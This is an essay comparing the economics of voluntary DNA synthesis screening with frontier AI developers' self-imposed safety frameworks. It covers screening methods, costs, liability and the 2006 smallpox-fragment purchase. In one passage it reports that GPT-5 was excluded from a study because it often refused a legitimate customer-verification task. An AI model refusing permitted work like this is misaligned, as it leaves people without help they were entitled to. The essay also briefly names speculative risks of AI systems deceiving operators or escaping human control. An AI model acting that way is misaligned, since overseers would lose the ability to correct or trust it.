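# Why DNA synthesis companies could afford voluntary safety screening, and whether frontier AI developers can

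## The two industries and the argument that compares them

DNA synthesis screening means checking an order for custom-made DNA, and the customer who placed it, for signs of biological danger before the DNA ships. Five of the largest manufacturers agreed on a common screening protocol in 2009, and many others have screened since, although no general law required it. More recently, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have begun to publish their own safety rules. Both are self-regulation, meaning safety rules that companies set for themselves and that no government enforces. The DNA industry has the longer record, so it is a natural place to look for evidence about whether the AI rules will last.

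Van der Kley (2026) points out in *Voluntary Weapons Control* that private companies overwhelmingly control both technologies. He adds that states have had limited interest in regulating new technologies that could be used to make bioweapons, because such weapons have been ineffective on the battlefield.

### What a DNA synthesis provider sells, and how it screens

A DNA synthesis provider makes DNA to a sequence that the customer sends in. Its customers are research laboratories and companies, whose uses for the DNA include developing vaccines, crops and industrial microbes. The products range from pools of short strands (oligonucleotides) to constructs several thousand letters long, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a policy paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC). Customers are used to fast delivery. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe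 and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) reports that short strands arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and that a gene-length fragment takes about a week.

A segment of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself, but people worry that a skilled person could use such segments to rebuild a virus or make an existing microbe more dangerous. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London flat, which drew considerable attention to who was checking such orders.

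Screening has two parts. In sequence screening, the provider compares the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones to look for a sequence of concern, meaning one that could contribute to the harmfulness of a pathogen or toxin and so needs review. In customer screening, the provider checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. The provider then decides whether to fulfil, delay or reject it, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains.

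A sequence match is weak evidence that an order is dangerous. Pathogens share many "housekeeping" genes with harmless organisms, so software that flags every resemblance to a pathogen produces many false alarms. Someone then has to review each flagged order and perhaps write to the customer, which EBRC describes as slow and therefore costly. Checking customers is also complicated, because many people in one laboratory may order through a single account and some sales go through distributors, so the provider may never deal directly with whoever will use the DNA.

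### The 2009 protocol and the 2010 guidance

On 24 November 2009 Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced that they had formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). By their own estimate they held about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The founding statement, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, which Bionity (2009) carried under the same title, lists what each member agreed to do:

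- screen the complete sequence of every synthetic gene order, and the proteins it could encode, against a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one of the large public sequence databanks;
- establish the identity of every customer and clear them for delivery, with special attention to genes from the most tightly regulated pathogens;
- keep screening, customer and order records for at least eight years;
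- comply with the laws that already governed making, holding and shipping such material.

Members also reserved the right to refuse any order and to notify the authorities about a problematic one, so each company decides for itself whether to do so. According to EBRC, a provider must show that it can screen orders to join the consortium, but the consortium does not require a retest later.

A GenScript vice president said in the announcement that each founding company had already spent several years putting internal sequence and customer screening in place. The protocol was therefore a fairly small step for them, since it added only a common version of that screening.

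Three days after the announcement, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft recommendations on the same problem. It issued the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, on 13 October 2010. HHS recommended that providers screen both the customer and the sequence for every order of double-stranded DNA. Following the guidance was voluntary, though parts of it restated companies' existing obligations under export and pathogen laws.

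HHS recommended a "Best Match" method for screening the sequence. The provider compares each stretch of 200 base pairs (the letters of double-stranded DNA) with a public database such as GenBank. One way to do this is to slide a 200-letter window along the order one letter at a time, which takes 801 comparisons for an order of 1,000 base pairs. The order counts as a hit if the closest match belongs to a Select Agent or Toxin, one of the pathogens and toxins whose possession US law restricts. The provider also translates the DNA into the proteins it could encode and compares those, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. For foreign orders, the list of dangerous agents also includes those under US export control.

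HHS deliberately defined sequences of concern narrowly. It accepted that sequences outside the official lists could also be dangerous, but it saw no clear criteria that every provider could use to identify them consistently.

HHS recommended that providers screen customers by collecting a name, addresses and institutional affiliation, checking government lists of prohibited parties, and watching for "red flags" such as a request to mislabel the package or an offer to pay more than the usual price. After a hit or a red flag, the provider should find out what the DNA was for and contact the institution's biosafety officer or a supervisor. If the customer had no institution, the provider should look for past publications or ask for references. If doubts remained, it should call the FBI. HHS also recommended keeping records for eight years, as in the IGSC protocol.

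Cost shaped this guidance. HHS said it had written theguidance in light of providers' existing protocols, so that companies could follow it "without unnecessary cost". The draft had exempted orders shorter than 200 base pairs, but HHS dropped the exemption after commenters argued that it had no scientific basis and that most providers already screened everything. Some later accounts, including *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017), still give 200 base pairs as the minimum. The draft had also treated unusually large or repeated orders as suspicious, and HHS deleted that red flag when customers and providers said such orders were routine. The guidance did not cover single-stranded oligonucleotides, mainly because double-stranded DNA was the easier starting material for someone trying to build a dangerous agent, but also because HHS thought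 screening would be a significant burden for companies selling the short strands.

No US law yet covers all providers. The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026, but it requires only buyers with federal life-science funding to use suppliers that screen. It does not cover privately funded buyers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation that wants Congress to pass a law covering everyone.

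### What a frontier AI developer sells, and what it promises

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. Individuals and firms subscribe to an assistant that writes, answers questions and produces software, and other companies pay by use to build a model into their own products. Each answer takes computing power, so the developer pays to run the model as well as to train it. One model serves a very large number of customers at once, for purposes the developer does not know in advance.

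The same breadth is the source of the danger. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) mentions help with finding software vulnerabilities and the possibility that future systems could provide instructions for acquiring biological weapons. It also discusses more speculative risks, such as systems that deceive their operators or escape human control.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published early examples in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. The developer promises not to go further with a model that has the capability, or comes close, until certain safeguards are in place. These might be filters on what the model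 will answer or stronger protection against theft of the model. The developer writes the thresholds, usually runs the tests, and can revise the policy.

AI governance also includes measures beyond such policies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the European Union has introduced requirements to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, test them adversarially and report incidents. It lists the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, among international mechanisms that remain largely voluntary.

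### Add-on costs and product costs

Safety measures cost money in both industries, but these costs can be of two kinds. An add-on cost leaves the product and its delivery date almost unchanged, while a product cost makes the main product later, less capable or more expensive to run.

When a laboratory orders a harmless gene, the provider's spending on screening software and staff is an add-on cost. The software compares the sequence with its databases and finds no match, and the laboratory receives the molecule it ordered at about the time it expected. An AI developer would face product costs if tests showed that its finished model could help someone make a weapon. It might delay the release by two months to build a filter, which would then use computing power on every request and turn away some biologists with legitimate questions.

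The distinction is one of degree. A flagged DNA order waits while a person reviews it, so a two-day review means that a short strand due overnight takes three days to arrive. If the provider refuses the order, the customer gets nothing. AI developers also have some add-on costs that need not delay a release, such as employing testers who work while engineers are still preparing the model for other reasons. The difference lies largely in how much of the business a delay affects. A DNA provider can hold one suspicious order and ship the rest, whereas a developer that holds a new model withholds it from every customer.

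### The argument

*Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a respectable case for self-regulation in gene synthesis. It argues that binding rules are slow to write and hard to change as the technology develops, so voluntary guidelines, with government policy to encourage responsible behaviour, are the better tool. Someone could extend this argument to AI, which also changes quickly, and cite the screening record as proof that competing companies will restrain themselves.

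Many people who know both fields don't go that far. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) discusses the voluntary measures of AI companies alongside those of more than 30 DNA providers. It calls them a positive step but tells the US government that they do not replace federal guidance. This is a view about what government should do, and it leaves open whether the DNA record is evidence about AI companies at all. The argument that it is not evidence is as follows.

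1. Screening cost DNA companies little compared with what they sold.
2. Reputation, liability and customers gave them reason enough to pay.
3. So the large companies screened voluntarily.
4. AI safety measures impose product costs in a market where the lead changes quickly.
5. AI developers' private reasons for caution do not cover those costs.

Conclusion: the DNA record gives no ground to expect AI self-regulation to hold.

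The first premise is about relative cost, so the price of screening an order has to be compared with the price of the DNA. The premise has support from leaders in both industries. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined leaders of DNA companies in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise. They asked Congress to make screening compulsory and described it as one of the "least disruptive" biosecurity measures available.

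Testimony from the industry supports the second premise. GENEART's chief executive said in the founding statement that the industry's growth depended on "an impeccable safety record". DiEuliis and colleagues add that suppliers had a legal motive, because they were uncertain what liability they would face if someone linked their products to a biological weapon.

The word "so" in the third premise means that the companies screened because the cost was low. If they screened mainly because they expected a law, or because their founders thought it was right, then the low cost was perhaps only a convenience, and the comparison with AI has to rest on something else.

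The fourth premise combines a claim about delay with a claim about competition, and the argument needs both. A company can tolerate a two-month delay if its customers have nowhere better to go, but this is much harder if a rival may release a stronger model in the meantime. Schuett and colleagues cite work on AI races suggesting that companies may sacrifice safety to win if they expect the winner to take everything.

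Their chapter is also the clearest statement of the fifth premise. They expect market incentives to push developers to underinvest in safety unless government regulates, partly because frontier systems impose costs on people other than the developer, which economists call negative externalities. A developer that counts only its own losses will invest less in safety than the public would want. The same is true of a DNA provider, so the fifth premise has to be that private incentives that were large enough to justify screening are too small to justify delaying or weakening a model.

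Even if this conclusion is right, AI self-regulation might still hold for other reasons, but anyone who expects it to would need evidence from outside the DNA industry.

The main reply is that AI safety does cost more, but this doesn't settle the question, because a larger market also brings more money for safety and more to lose from an accident. A large AI developer can afford research teams and outside testers that a DNA provider selling a cheap product could never pay for. If one of its models played a part in a disaster, the developer could lose business customers, face lawsuits and prompt the regulation it had hoped to avoid. On this view, the fourth premise is incomplete because it includes only the costs that grow with the market, not the benefits.

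A defender of the argument will answer that money cannot restore a lost lead, and that much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Schuett and colleagues note that the damage could exceed what a developer can pay. Beyond that limit, the company pays no more compensation, however much worse the harm to the public.

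## What it costs to screen a DNA order

The first premise of the argument is that screening cost DNA companies little compared with what they sold. The simplest way to test this is to price each step of an order. In the process that *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes, the provider checks who the customer is when they open an account, and the shipping address and payment method when they place an order. If the screening software flags the sequence, staff look more closely at the customer and the intended use, which is called follow-up screening.

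### The software

Comparing sequences costs almost nothing. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, which compares scrambled versions of short pieces of the order so that the provider never has to send the sequence itself. Its developers estimate that a very large provider, screening 300 billion base pairs a year, would need three desktop computers at $2,000 each or a cloud server at $4,000 a year. At the cloud price, screening a gene of 1,000 base pairs costs about a thousandth of a cent. One desktop would be enough for most providers. The central servers would need $50,000 of hardware, which the developers expect to be enough to screen all the DNA synthesised in the world for five years.

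These are the developers' own estimates, and they cover computing but not the engineering work of connecting the software to a company's ordering system. Still, the amounts are so small that a large error would hardly matter. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), notes that free tools can screen thousands of base pairs per second and concludes that providers can no longer credibly call sequence screening too expensive. Companies that want more support can buy commercial software.

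### The staff

Much of the checking involved in opening an account is work the provider would do anyway. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, describe forms written by IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva that supports DNA screening and employs two of the three authors. The form for new customers covers much the same details as the 2010 HHS guidance, and many providers already collect them because they need them to deliver the order. The extra work is checking the name against government watchlists and checking that the email address matches the institution.

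The larger expense comes when the software flags an order. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites UK estimates from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. Averaged over all gene-length orders, sequence screening costs £0.10 per order and customer screening costs £0.95. For a flagged order, sequence screening costs £0.53 and customer screening costs £73. The two customer screening figures are consistent if the software flags about 1.3 per cent of orders, because 1.3 per cent of £73 is £0.95.

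RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes a higher figure of €100 to check the customer behind each flagged order. RAND calls this conservative and notes that some companies cite $20. It also asked compliance staff at screening companies what share of orders they would flag if governments adopted a screening policy, and forecast 0.5 to 4 per cent. Spread over all orders, €100 per flag comes to €0.50 to €4 per order, and $20 per flag comes to $0.10 to $0.80.

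RAND's estimate isn't fully independent of the British one, because RAND adapted CLTR's model. Two of the CLTR researchers who built that model also worked on the Acelas experiment. Apart from the $20 that companies cite, the prices for customer checks therefore come from a small group of people using models and simulated orders, not from providers' accounts.

### An experiment with AI-assisted checks

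Acelas and colleagues, who first released their study as a preprint, wanted to know whether AI could gather the evidence for a follow-up check more cheaply than a person. They built 41 customer profiles from real scientists, whom they found through publications, patents and news articles, and paired each profile with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. For each profile, the screener had five tasks:

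- confirm that the customer works at the institution they named;
- confirm that the institution is a genuine life-science organisation;
- check that the email domain belongs to it;
- search export control and sanctions lists;
- find earlier work by the customer or institution that relates to the ordered sequence.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GLM 4.6 and MiniMax M2. Each model did the task once with web search alone and once with extra tools for searching a US sanctions list and databases of scientific publications. The researchers excluded several other models, including GPT-5, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. Two coauthors screened the same profiles by hand, about half each, as a human baseline.

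Gemini 2.5 Pro with the extra tools was right about whether to raise a concern 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.0 per cent for the humans. The study had only 41 profiles, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 10 to 14 percentage points, so this result doesn't show that either was better.

The difference in cost was much larger. A manual check took 15.6 minutes on average, which comes to $14.04 at the assumed wage of $54 an hour. The AI-assisted check cost $1.18. Gemini gathered the information for 10 cents, and a person spent a little over a minute, or $1.08, reading its report and deciding what to do. Most of the cost was still human labour, so a cheaper model would save very little.

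Both prices leave out some costs. The $54 comes from advertised pay for customer service staff at a large DNA provider, and an experienced biologist may cost more. The researchers excluded the cost of training staff and setting up the software. They also stopped counting when the reviewer decided to ship the order, reject it or ask for more information, so correspondence with the customer would be extra. This is probably part of the reason $14.04 is so far below CLTR's £73 and RAND's €100.

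The accuracy result also has limits. The human screeners were not professionals and had no training for the task, and one author works at Aclid, which sells screening software. Every customer profile was honest and had a public record that a screener could find, whereas real customers include students and technicians with little online presence. In a separate test with a fabricated customer from "PathoSense Labs", eight of the ten model configurations accepted the company because they confused it with a real Belgian firm with almost the same web address. The $1.18 is the price of checking an honest, well-documented researcher, and a provider that wants protection against a careful impostor should expect to pay more.

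### The check as a share of the price

How much $14.04 matters depends on the size of the order. Suppose a new customer orders a gene for $140. That would buy at least 1,000 letters of DNA, based on IFP's estimate that the DNA for a complete poliovirus genome, about 7,500 letters long, now costs less than $1,000. The table shows each check as a share of what the customer pays.

| Purchase | Manual check ($14.04) | AI-assisted check ($1.18) |
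|---|---|---|
| One order at $70 | 20% | 1.7% |
| One order at $140 | 10% | 0.8% |
| One order at $210 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Twelve orders at $140, with one check | 0.8% | 0.07% |

A manual check costs a tenth of the price of a $140 order, which is a serious cost for a manufacturer. If the customer places such an order every month and the provider checks them once a year, the check costs 0.8 per cent of sales to that customer. Checking repeat customers once a year therefore saves about as much as using the AI.

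The example probably overstates the cost of an ordinary new account. Acelas and colleagues priced a follow-up check on someone ordering a sequence of concern, and the table applies that price to every new customer. A customer who orders harmless genes would normally need less checking, because the provider wouldn't have to search for related work or judge whether they should have a dangerous sequence.

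The example may be too optimistic for a flagged order. At RAND's figure of €100, the check would cost 71 per cent of the price of a €140 order, and the provider would probably lose money on the sale. A regular customer may also need a new check when they order a different sequence of concern. Providers can avoid some repeat checks by approving a customer for particular sequences and renewing the approval periodically, an option Acelas and colleagues mention.

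Providers can bear the occasional loss on a flagged order because flags are rare. If the software flags 1 per cent of orders and each check costs €100, checks add an average of €1 per order, or 0.7 per cent of a €140 sale. A company that specialises in work on dangerous pathogens would have far more flags, so the industry average would be a poor guide to its costs.

### Delay and refused sales

A flag costs a provider more than labour. Most orders pass the automated comparison without delay, but RAND notes that a manual review can hold up urgent or highly customised orders and make a provider seem less reliable. The delay is a bigger problem than the quarter of an hour a reviewer spends on an order. The order may have to wait while the customer finds a grant document or the provider tries to reach a biosafety officer, and Carter and colleagues report that these officers are not always easy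 to contact, "especially in the face of impatient customers". A laboratory that needs the DNA this week may buy from another company next time. The estimates above leave out this lost business because it is hard to price.

Refusing orders currently costs providers very little. RAND estimates that they reject less than 0.001 per cent of orders, so if the average order is $140, they lose less than a fifth of a cent in revenue per order. If governments adopt a screening policy, RAND expects providers to become more cautious and wrongly refuse between 0.01 and 0.11 per cent of the orders they screen. Even at the top of that range, the average loss is about 15 cents per $140 order, before subtracting what the provider saves by not making the DNA. However, a refused customer may take all their later business elsewhere, which could cost the provider more than the single order.

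### Why screening takes a growing share of the price

DNA has become much cheaper, but the labour cost of checking a customer has not fallen as fast. According to IFP, microbiologists spent $300,000 building the poliovirus genome in 2002, while the materials would cost less than $1,000 today. If a provider cuts the price of a gene from $140 to $70 but still pays $14.04 for a manual check, the check rises from 10 to 20 per cent of the price.

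Providers noticed this before AI could help them avoid it. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* summarises the comments the US government received when it updated its screening guidance. Some respondents said that the marginal cost of screening had risen as the cost of synthesis fell, and many said that the greatest cost was paying expert staff to review false alarms. Most comments still did not describe the guidance as an undue burden.

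Unclear standards add to the labour. Carter and colleagues compared four sets of rules and guidance from 2024 and found that they broadly agreed on what a provider should check, but left open how much evidence is enough. A provider has to decide whether a working email address proves a new customer's identity, or which documents would show that a start-up needs a sequence of concern. Customers often explain their order only as "research purposes", so staff have to ask again. Watchlists produce false matches between similar names, particularly those from non-Latin scripts. A rule that treats personal email addresses as suspicious also flags legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, who often use them even when they work at well-known universities.

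Sequence screening has the same problem. RAND reports that even IGSC members keep their own databases of sequences to flag and handle matches differently. In June 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ordered three plasmids (rings of DNA) for use in tests that detect mpox, smallpox and related viruses. The provider flagged the smallpox sequence and asked for follow-up screening. NIST then sent the same order to other providers and found that their processes differed. A customer like NIST may have to prepare different evidence for each supplier, and each supplier has to pay someone to review it.

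Clearer standards would reduce this work, because staff could apply a rule instead of debating each case. They would also make the AI-assisted check more reliable. In the Acelas experiment, 40 per cent of the errors the researchers examined occurred because screeners departed from the flagging criteria, and the written instructions did not cover some recurring cases.

### The bill for a whole industry

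RAND also estimated how much more providers serving the EU would spend on screening than they do now. Under mandatory rules, they would spend an average of €270 million more a year over ten years, with a range of €30 million to €870 million. Under voluntary guidance, the average is €7.9 million a year. That figure is small largely because RAND expects few additional orders to be screened, so it is a poor guide to the cost of screening each one.

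RAND's cost estimate for mandatory screening seems to contradict the first premise. The estimated cost to private actors, including the researchers who would have to comply as customers, is roughly 20 per cent of the size of the DNA market. The figure is high largely because of two assumptions. RAND assumes that each check costs €100, five times the price some companies cite. It also assumes that a legal duty brings costs that a voluntary practice does not, such as legal review and managers whose job is to prove compliance. In Annex A, RAND uses Canadian research on regulation and productivity to estimate that these indirect costs would be one to three times the direct ones, bringing the total for a €100 check to between €200 and €400. RAND applies this multiplier only to mandatory rules.

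The estimate is therefore poor evidence of what the large companies have been paying to screen voluntarily, since they could choose their own methods and did not have to satisfy a regulator. RAND says its provider costs may be much too high, because the major companies already have screening systems. The estimate does show that customer checks could become expensive if providers had to do many of them by hand with heavy paperwork. RAND did the study for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, but this doesn't obviously bias the cost estimates downwards, since high costs weaken the case for screening.

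### What a specialist provider can afford

The accounts of Twist Bioscience, a US company whose main business is synthetic DNA, give a sense of how much room a provider has in its budget. Twist Bioscience (2025) reported revenue of $376.6 million for its latest full financial year, 2025, up 20 per cent from the year before. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, rose from 42.6 to 50.7 per cent. That left about $191 million for research, sales and everything else. The company still lost $77.7 million over the year, according to the Associated Press' *Twist Bioscience* (2025).

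A company can therefore have a healthy gross margin and still make a large loss. If screening cost Twist 1 per cent of revenue, the bill would be about $3.8 million, or 2 per cent of its gross profit. That is a noticeable expense, but removing it would have reduced the 2025 loss by only 5 per cent. If screening cost 10 per cent of revenue, as a manual check does on a $140 order, the bill would be nearly $38 million, almost half of the loss. These amounts are hypothetical, and Twist's revenue also includes products for DNA sequencing, but they suggest that a specialist provider can afford the lower cost and would struggle with the higher one.

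Twist's finances have since improved. Pulse 2.0's *Twist Bioscience* reports that, in its results for the quarter that ended in June 2026, the company forecast full-year revenue of $456 million to $457 million and a gross margin above 52 per cent. It also expected to break even in the next quarter on adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that excludes interest, tax and several other costs. Gene shipments rose by 56 per cent in the June quarter, while the company expected full-year revenue to rise by about 21 per cent. Those figures cover different periods and products, so they do not measure the fall in gene prices. But if the number of genes keeps growing faster than revenue, a provider that checks orders by hand will see its screening costs grow faster than its income.

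Comparing Twist with the industry is harder, because market-research firms count different things when they estimate the size of the market. RAND cites figures that put the global markets for DNA synthesis and for synthetic biology more broadly in the low single-digit billions of dollars. For the EU, it gives a range of $800 million to $1,085 million. Because estimates of the world market disagree, RAND's model selects one of several at random each time it runs. It then uses a guessed average price to convert revenue into a number of orders.

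This uncertainty affects the total bill more than the cost of screening one order. If the market is twice as large as RAND thinks, there are roughly twice as many orders to screen and twice as much revenue to pay for screening them. DNA synthesis is a small industry by all of the estimates. RAND cites one analysis in which GenScript, Thermo Fisher, Twist, IDT and Eurofins, all IGSC members, together take 45 to 50 per cent of the world's gene synthesis revenue.

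### For whom screening is cheap

Screening is most likely to be cheap for large providers with regular institutional customers. They can spread the cost of a check over many orders, and a university with a known biosafety office takes less time to verify than a new company. They also have enough flagged orders to justify trained staff or an AI-assisted system. The IGSC's founders were in this position in 2009, and DNA was more expensive then, so an hour of staff time was a smaller share of the price. But their software may have raised more false alarms, and nobody has published what they spent.

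A small provider that sells cheap DNA to many first-time customers has a much weaker case for screening. It can use the same free software as other providers, but the cost of checking each customer is a larger share of a smaller sale. IFP says that manual checks have been laborious enough to deter smaller companies from screening at all. It also warns that as margins shrink, providers that screen lose more business to those that do not. AI-assisted checks could remove much of this disadvantage, but the provider would still have to pay someone to deal with suspicious or poorly documented customers.

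Laboratories could easily afford to pay more for DNA to cover screening. Synthetic DNA usually accounts for less than 1 per cent of a research budget, according to RAND, so even a 20 per cent price rise would usually add less than 0.2 per cent to the cost of research. But a provider that raises its prices alone may still lose orders to a cheaper competitor. The first premise is therefore reasonable for the large companies the argument is about, as long as most of their orders raise no flag and their customers come back, but it does not hold for every company that sells DNA.

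## Why DNA synthesis companies agreed to pay for screening

Companies need a reason to pay for even a cheap check, because they would save money as soon as they stopped screening. The argument's second premise is that reputation, liability and customers gave them enough reason. A wish to influence regulation or the founders' own convictions could also have led them to pay.

### The smallpox purchase of 2006

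On 9 May 2006 James Randerson, science correspondent of *The Guardian*, wrote to Drew Endy, a biological engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Randerson planned to ask a DNA company for a fragment of a dangerous gene, to find out how easily a terrorist could do the same, and he wanted help choosing a safe fragment. Randerson and Endy (2006) contains their emails, with Endy's notes.

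Endy told Randerson by phone that the concern was real but that people in the field were already acting on it. Endy thought a high-profile demonstration would make misuse more likely without helping to solve the problem. Randerson instead got help from Robert Jones of Craic Computing, the Seattle firm that developed the screening program Blackwatch. Jones suggested a 120-letter piece of the gene for a protein in the outer envelope of the smallpox virus. The protein is not a toxin, and Jones made seven changes to the sequence so that a cell could not produce the protein from it. Randerson understood that Blackwatch would still flag the altered piece.

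Randerson asked Endy to check that the fragment was safe. Endy declined, and warned that it might still produce a small piece of protein that could trigger a false alarm in environmental tests for smallpox. He copied his reply to the newspaper's readers' editor and secretly to contacts at gene synthesis companies, so that they would not unknowingly help the project. Randerson answered that quoting experts who thought such a purchase possible would make a far weaker story than actually making one. In his last email, on 15 May, Endy asked him to consider "reporting the news instead of creating it".

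The fragment that Randerson finally bought was shorter, at 78 letters. It had three changes to make it harmless and was posted to a home in London, according to an AFP report in Trend's *Deadly viruses can be assembled with purchases over the Internet* (2006). Morton's *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* (2006) reported that the supplier, VH Bio of Gateshead in the north of England, had not run the order through software that looks for dangerous genomes. The company's chairman, Alan Volkers, said it did not usually screen orders of fewer than 100 letters, according to Down To Earth's *DNA sequences of smallpox and other pathogens available online* (2006). VH Bio also said it had not known that the DNA came from smallpox, so Endy's warning either did not reach the company or did not help it recognise the order.

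*The Guardian* ran the story on its front page on 14 June. It claimed that a terrorist could order consecutive lengths of the genome and join them together, but conceded that this was "beyond the skills and equipment of the kitchen chemist". The Register's *UK paper buys smallpox online* (2006) pointed out that the full genome has 185,000 letters, which makes the fragment about 0.04 per cent of it. Carlson's *Comments on Mail Ordering Smallpox Genes* (2006) called the story neither well reported nor particularly useful.

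### A reputation that companies share

The story could hurt the industry even if Carlson was right about the science. A reader who had never heard of VH Bio had no reason to distinguish it from Blue Heron, which had been screening for some time. If customers and politicians judge DNA companies as a group, a failure at one company, even a near miss, hurts them all.

The timing makes it unlikely that the story started the industry's efforts, though it may at most have sped them up. Endy mentioned in his emails that academics and companies would meet in Berkeley on 22 May, three weeks before the article appeared, to finalise a common screening scheme. That summer Blue Heron, GENEART, Integrated DNA Technologies and four other companies formed the first consortium, the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis. According to Issues in Science and Technology, its members wanted to make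 their practices consistent, and by October 2007 they had agreed with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. But the consortium depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive, so concern for the industry's reputation was apparently not enough to make the companies pay for staff to protect it.

When companies share a reputation, the largest have the most to lose from damage to it. Suppose a scandal would cost the industry $50 million in lost sales, spread in proportion to market share. The five founders of the IGSC held about 80 per cent of capacity, or 16 per cent each on average, so they would lose an average of about $8 million each. A company with 1 per cent of the market would lose $500,000. The small company may do better as a free rider, avoiding the cost of screening while benefiting from the reputation of the companies that pay for it.

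### Liability, and why it stops at a company's assets

A company might also screen because it fears a lawsuit. Under the "reasonable person" standard in American tort law, a court could hold a provider responsible for failing to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken. *Issues in Science and Technology* gives the example of a provider that ships a suspicious order to a post office box.

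People suing a DNA provider would first have to prove that the DNA came from that provider. They would have to show that the weapon contained synthetic DNA, identify who made it, and trace it from the maker to the attacker, and any of these steps could fail. An attacker might join pieces from several suppliers, and a working virus copies itself, so investigators may find only copies. Several companies could also have made the same sequence. Order records would help, but careful companies are the ones that keep them, and a provider that keeps none may be harder to sue.

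Even victims with a perfect case could recover only what the company's assets and insurance cover. A company is legally separate from its shareholders, who can normally lose the money they invested but not their houses or savings. If a court awards more than the company can pay, the company goes bankrupt and the victims share what is left, so any damage beyond that point costs the company nothing more.

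Comparing a company's expected loss with the public's shows the effect on incentives. Let *p* be the chance in a given year that someone causes a disaster with the company's DNA, and *q* the chance that the victims then trace the DNA to the company and win in court. Let *D* be the damage and *A* the company's assets, including insurance. The company's expected loss is *p* × *q* × *D* if *D* is less than *A*, and *p* × *q* × *A* if *D* is greater. The public's expected loss is *p* × *D* in both cases.

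Suppose a provider has assets of $20 million, a disaster would cost $10 billion, and the victims would have a one in four chance of winning in court. If screening reduced the yearly risk of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the public would gain $900,000 a year, but the company would save only $450. At a dollar an order, $450 would pay for screening 450 orders. These numbers are invented, but the gap is so wide that the company would have far too little reason to screen even if the numbers were quite different.

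A founder might pay much more than $450 to avoid a small chance of losing the whole company, because that loss would be a personal catastrophe. The law was also unclear, and DiEuliis and colleagues treat that uncertainty as a motive in itself. The 2010 HHS guidance then gave companies cheap protection, because a provider that followed it could argue that it had acted as a reasonable company would. Liability therefore gave companies a reason to meet the official standard but little reason to exceed it.

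The threat of liability was weakest for companies with little to lose. Codon Devices, a member of the 2006 consortium, went bankrupt in 2009 (Torrance and Kahl, *Synthetic Biology Standards and Intellectual Property*, 2012). Anyone who later traced misused DNA to Codon could probably have recovered little money.

### Customers who ask for screening

Customers can give a provider a more immediate reason to screen, because the provider loses sales if they buy elsewhere. By 2010, the drug company AstraZeneca required its DNA suppliers to comply with screening guidelines, according to Issues in Science and Technology. A company that large can insist on screening because it buys in volume from suppliers that compete hard on price, and it can easily afford to pay slightly more.

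Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied why private rules like these hold. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* (Engelhardt and Maurer, 2012) models an industry in which "upstream" firms make a tool such as synthetic DNA and "downstream" firms use it to develop products such as medicines. A disaster would expose the upstream firms to lawsuits. It might also lead to regulations so strict that the downstream firms lose the profits they expected from new products. The downstream firms therefore have their own reason to want careful suppliers.

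Engelhardt and Maurer find that when customers have strong market power, the standard they impose approaches the one that would be best overall. They also find that fear of backlash is never an adequate substitute for full liability and even makes matters worse. Their model therefore supports private standards only when there are customers who are large enough to dictate terms and who expect to suffer if a supplier is careless.

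If those conditions hold, "voluntary" is a little misleading. Maurer has observed that screening is not voluntary at all if companies do it because they could not compete otherwise. In *How to Control Dual-Use Technologies in the Age of Global Commerce* (2010), Maurer and Fischer went further and presented the DNA standards as a way to control other dangerous technologies. Both men had helped write one of those standards, so they were not neutral judges of its success.

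But AstraZeneca is only one customer, and a university laboratory that orders a single gene has much less power over its supplier. *Nature*'s editors wrote that it was "just a hope" that customers would punish companies that refused to cooperate.

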